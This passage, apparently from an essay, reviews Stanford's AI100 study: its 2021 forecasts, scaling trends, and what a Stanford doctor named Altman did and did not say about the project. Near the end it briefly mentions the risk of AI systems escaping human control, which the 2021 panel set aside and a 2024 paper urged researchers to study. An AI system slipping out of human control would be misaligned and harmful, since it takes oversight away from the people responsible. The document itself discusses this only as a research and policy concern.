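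A footnote in SQ3 sets a higher bar, requiring a machine to come up with an interesting new conjecture and prove it in a way that people understand. The Riemann proof does not quite meet it. Riemann made the conjecture, Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, and nobody can read 17 million lines, although a version of 76,000 lines followed within days. Still, after this proof it would be unreasonable to say that mathematical discovery is beyond AI. The 2021 panel gave no date for mathematical discovery, but the target for another challenge on its list, an AI scientist whose discoveries merit a Nobel Prize, was 2050.

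### Why insiders underestimated scaling

AI100 has itself criticised these forecasts. Altman moderated the seminar on the third report, where Wooldridge was due to discuss why, in Stanford HAI's words, "the field's own insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go".

The 2021 panel knew about the evidence for scaling. In SQ3 it noted that performance appeared to follow a power law, a regular curve on which larger models and more data keep bringing improvement. If every tenfold increase in computing power cut a model's errors by 10%, for example, errors would fall from 100 to 90, then 81, then about 73. Each step would take ten times as much computing power as the last and reduce errors by slightly less. The same curve can therefore support a sceptic who thinks the method will soon become too expensive and an optimist who notes that it hasn't stopped working.

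The curve also doesn't show which new abilities will appear as errors fall. The panel reported a widespread belief that major advances would instead need systems that were better at transferring learning to new tasks, and thought this would probably require combining statistics with symbolic logic. It also had good reason to distrust test scores, because some language models had done well by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. Though reasonable, these views led the panel to give too little weight to a trend it could already see.

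The 2026 panel has made a similar forecast. It wrote that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that the computing power for the best models costs too much, two of the limits its predecessors had named. Its conclusion is more modest than theirs. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more computing power used while a model works out an answer, none of which would mean the end of deep learning.

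Nvidia, which makes AI chips, accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025, Constantin reported. Yet the panel found no sign of AI's economic effect in national statistics or in companies' returns, which is one reason for its caution. "AI is not yet paying its way," it wrote. The 2021 panel had also found no large effect on the economy, and suggested this might be because only narrow parts of the economy used AI. That explanation is harder to accept now that 88% of organisations have adopted AI, according to the Stanford HAI report.

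Newer data cast some doubt on the idea that progress in training is slowing. On 22 November 2026, 12 days after the third AI100 report came out, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. METR noted in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

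The record covers only OpenAI's models, which the company tested on its own code. Loss can fall because of better algorithms as well as more computing power, and the 2026 panel expected better algorithms. So the panel may yet be right that size matters less than it did. But anyone who took its remarks on limits to mean that AI was about to slow down would have repeated the mistake of 2021.

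## What Altman himself has said about the study

Altman's quoted remarks about AI100 come from two Stanford announcements, one at the launch in December 2014 and one about the workshops in November 2019. Both predate the 2021 report, so neither is an endorsement of its findings. He has since appeared at three public events about the study, but the published announcements and write-ups attribute no particular opinion to him.

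### Why a university should run the study

At the launch, Altman explained why a university was the best home for such a long project. He said nobody could be sure what AI would mean in 30, 50 or 70 years, or how to study it, but it was "a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around" and involved in whatever mattered by then. The quotation appears in domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015). Future Timeline (2014) had published much of the same text a few weeks earlier, so both sites were almost certainly reprinting Stanford's own announcement.

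This argument is more about survival than expertise. In 2014 a sponsor who only wanted strong AI research could have gone to a company's laboratory. But companies change owners and drop projects, and a group built around one generation's methods may be studying the wrong thing 50 years later. A university will probably outlast both, and it can turn to its other departments if AI changes radically.

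John Hennessy, then Stanford's president, gave another reason, citing the university's "pioneering role in AI". Horvitz chose Stanford partly because he had studied computer science and medicine there, alongside Altman, in the late 1980s. Their shared past may explain how Altman joined the project, and the announcement said the two men had formed the first committee together. But The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) names only Hennessy as having heard Horvitz's proposal.

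Horvitz, not Altman, explained why the study should last a century. He said it was difficult to anticipate all the opportunities and issues, "so we need to create an enduring process".

Twelve years later, the first half of Altman's bet looks safe, since Stanford still hosts AI100 and the third report came out on schedule. The second half is less certain. One of the 2026 takeaways Smith lists is that a small number of US and Chinese actors dominate the development of the most advanced AI. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) had already called for measures to give universities more data and computing power and to stop industry from drawing away their staff. A university can study systems it could not afford to build, but it then depends on what the companies choose to disclose.

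At the launch, Altman talked only about how to keep a study going and didn't say whether he was hopeful or worried about AI. Horvitz called himself "very optimistic about the future", and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, another member of the first committee, said that nobody would be putting the genie back in the bottle.

### What he said about the 2019 workshops

Altman came closer to discussing the substance of the 2021 report in Stanford University's *Stanford-led snapshot of artificial intelligence reveals challenges* (2019). AI100's organisers had found that AI was advancing faster than they expected and wanted to discuss some issues before the next full report. Altman said the reports from two workshops gave an intermediate snapshot that could guide the next round of discussion.

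Altman's most specific remark was about software that makes predictions. "They train on data from the past to predict the future," he said. Because things change in any field, people have to update or reevaluate such systems.

Suppose a hospital's software has learned that 20 of every 100 patients with a certain infection get worse within a day. A new drug then cuts the number to 10. The software will keep predicting 20, twice the actual number, until someone updates it by retraining it on newer records. A re-evaluation only compares the predictions with what happened to recent patients, which is cheaper and may show that the software still works.

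The "Prediction in Practice" workshop went further and proposed expiration dates for such models. A hospital would have to stop using a model on its expiration date unless someone had shown that it still worked, instead of using it until someone noticed that it had failed. The article does not say whether Altman supported the idea.

Altman and the Study Panel agree on this subject, though the panel was more pessimistic about whether hospitals could keep up. In his remark, Altman didn't say who would do the checking or who would pay for it. David Robinson of Cornell, one of the workshop's organisers, said in the same article that people should examine how users interpret a prediction as closely as they examine the prediction itself. The panel raised that concern too when it warned about judges and police officers who treat probabilities as certainties.

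Altman also said there was now "a particular emphasis on the humanities" and how they interact with AI. The article gives no reason for the change, and he may just have been describing who came to the workshops. Fay Niker, a philosophy lecturer at the University of Stirling, chaired the "Coding Caring" workshop and called the idea of a technical fix for loneliness "baffling".

The 2021 report fits this remark only loosely. In announcing it, Stanford HAI named computer science and three social sciences: public policy, psychology and sociology. The humanities are most visible in the report's answer on care, which relies on the ethicist Nel Noddings. Altman may have been using "humanities" broadly, or the committee's priorities may have shifted slightly while it was recruiting the panel. He was describing a trend and did not say how much influence philosophers, for example, should have over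 the design of medical software.

Stanford University reported that, according to Altman, both workshops concluded that AI needs regulation. This is a journalist's paraphrase of Altman's account of what other people had decided, so it doesn't show that Altman himself called for regulation. He evidently thought the conclusion worth passing on, but that is at most a weak sign that he sympathized with it.

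The conclusion was also very general. The "Prediction in Practice" workshop put more weight on outside regulation than "Coding Caring" did, because the latter dealt mainly with how to design the technology. The article left open whether the industry could regulate itself or who else should oversee it. The panel tried to answer those questions two years later by proposing impact assessments, experiments before rule-making and private regulators. Someone could agree that AI needs regulation and still reject all three proposals, so the 2019 remark doesn't show whether Altman liked them.

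### Events at which he spoke or moderated

In January 2021, AIhub published an article about a session at IJCAI, an international AI conference. It reports the views of the six speakers as a group, without showing which, if any, were Altman's. The speakers said the workshops had involved people who had built AI for high-stakes uses and knew what it was like to maintain it as part of a larger system. They also valued AI100 for repeatedly examining how society sees AI. The three workshop organisers among the speakers probably made most of the remarks about the workshops.

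The publicity for the 2021 report includes even less comment from Altman. Stanford HAI quoted Littman and Stone in its 16 September announcement, but not him. Stanford HAI's event page links to a recording of the online presentation that followed.

Stanford HAI's *AI100 Agenda* (2021) shows that Altman had a small planned part in two one-hour broadcasts. Each began with a five-minute welcome that he shared with Stone and Littman. If they divided the welcomes equally, Altman had a little over three minutes in all. In each broadcast, Littman then moderated a 25-minute discussion with members of the Study Panel, which had written the report, and gave the closing remarks. Seven panel members took part across the two broadcasts. Altman may have said more during the audience questions, for which the agenda lists no speakers.

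On 18 November 2026 Altman moderated Michael Wooldridge's seminar on the third report, which Stanford HAI scheduled for 75 minutes. The talk was to cover the 12 standing questions and two "deep dives", then return to the forecasts of 2021. The announcement presents this last part as Wooldridge's, so it shouldn't be read as Altman's verdict on the earlier panel. Altman's questions as moderator would also be poor evidence of his views, since good moderators often raise objections they don't share.

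The same caution applies to *The Future of Everything*, a podcast that Altman hosts for Stanford's engineering school. According to Stanford Engineering, his guests in an episode on the innovation economy urged policymakers and researchers to protect workers and to use AI to improve education and medicine. These recommendations resemble parts of the AI100 reports, but they came from the guests.

### Medicine, care and loss of control

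Altman had already published an opinion on bias in medical data in his 2020 policy brief on medical imaging. The brief was about geography, while the panel's melanoma example is about skin colour. The two gaps are related but different, because images of patients of every skin colour could still come from hospitals in only a few places, with their own equipment and common diseases. Altman would probably accept the panel's general warning about people missing from the data. The brief does not show what he thought of the panel's stronger suggestion that gains for the average patient may come at the expense of the most vulnerable.

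The 2019 article quotes Niker, not Altman, on care. Altman's work as a doctor does not show whether he shares the panel's objections to replacing human carers with robots.

Neither of his two quoted statements mentions losing control of AI. Horvitz had included the subject in his original list of 18 topics, which The Stanford Daily mentioned, but Altman's joining the project does not show how seriously he took each topic. The omission does not mean much, because his remarks were only a few sentences chosen for news articles, one about where to host a study and the other about workshops on care and prediction.

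The announcement of the 2021 report that called Altman a leader of AI100 also said that the panel "does not envision a dystopian scenario" in which superintelligent machines take over the world. That sentence is not Altman's, though readers could mistake it for his. Stanford HAI credits Kevin Stacey of Brown University, where Littman taught, as the contributor.

Altman's comment also goes a little further than the panel did. He said he does not foresee a loss of control, while the panel mentioned that danger briefly and then set it aside for the time being to discuss present ones.

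### The "Ten Priorities" paper

Other leaders of AI100 have been much more direct about loss of control. In April 2024, Horvitz and colleagues published ten recommendations, the tenth of which was to prioritize studying possible catastrophes, such as the use of AI to design fast-spreading pathogens and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". They wanted researchers to simulate such threats and build in safeguards, and governments to pass laws barring powerful systems from the market unless they meet standards of due diligence.

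Their third recommendation, also about regulation, called for audits and laws that would encourage companies to report and deal with unexpected new abilities in their systems. In 2021, by contrast, the Study Panel wrote about regulation mostly in connection with uses such as lending, policing and medicine. The four authors still addressed those nearer problems. They put safety and fairness together in one recommendation, gave another to disinformation, and said that short-term and long-term effects were both critically important.

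Horvitz, Vincent Conitzer, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone wrote the paper "from the perspective of a founder and leaders" of AI100. Altman was not a co-author, and that phrase does not make the paper a statement by the whole Standing Committee or by the faculty director.

Altman's absence from the author list does not show whether he agreed with the paper. He had worked with Horvitz and Stone for years, but colleagues can differ a good deal, and Stone himself had helped the 2021 panel get past its disagreements. The authors were Horvitz, the founder; Conitzer, who chaired the committee at the time; Stone, who had chaired it before him; and McIlraith, who was due to succeed him. Altman held a different post, so the list would probably have looked the same whatever he thought.

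The paper is better evidence about the people now running the study. McIlraith, who signed the recommendation on catastrophic outcomes in 2024, chaired the Standing Committee when the third report came out.
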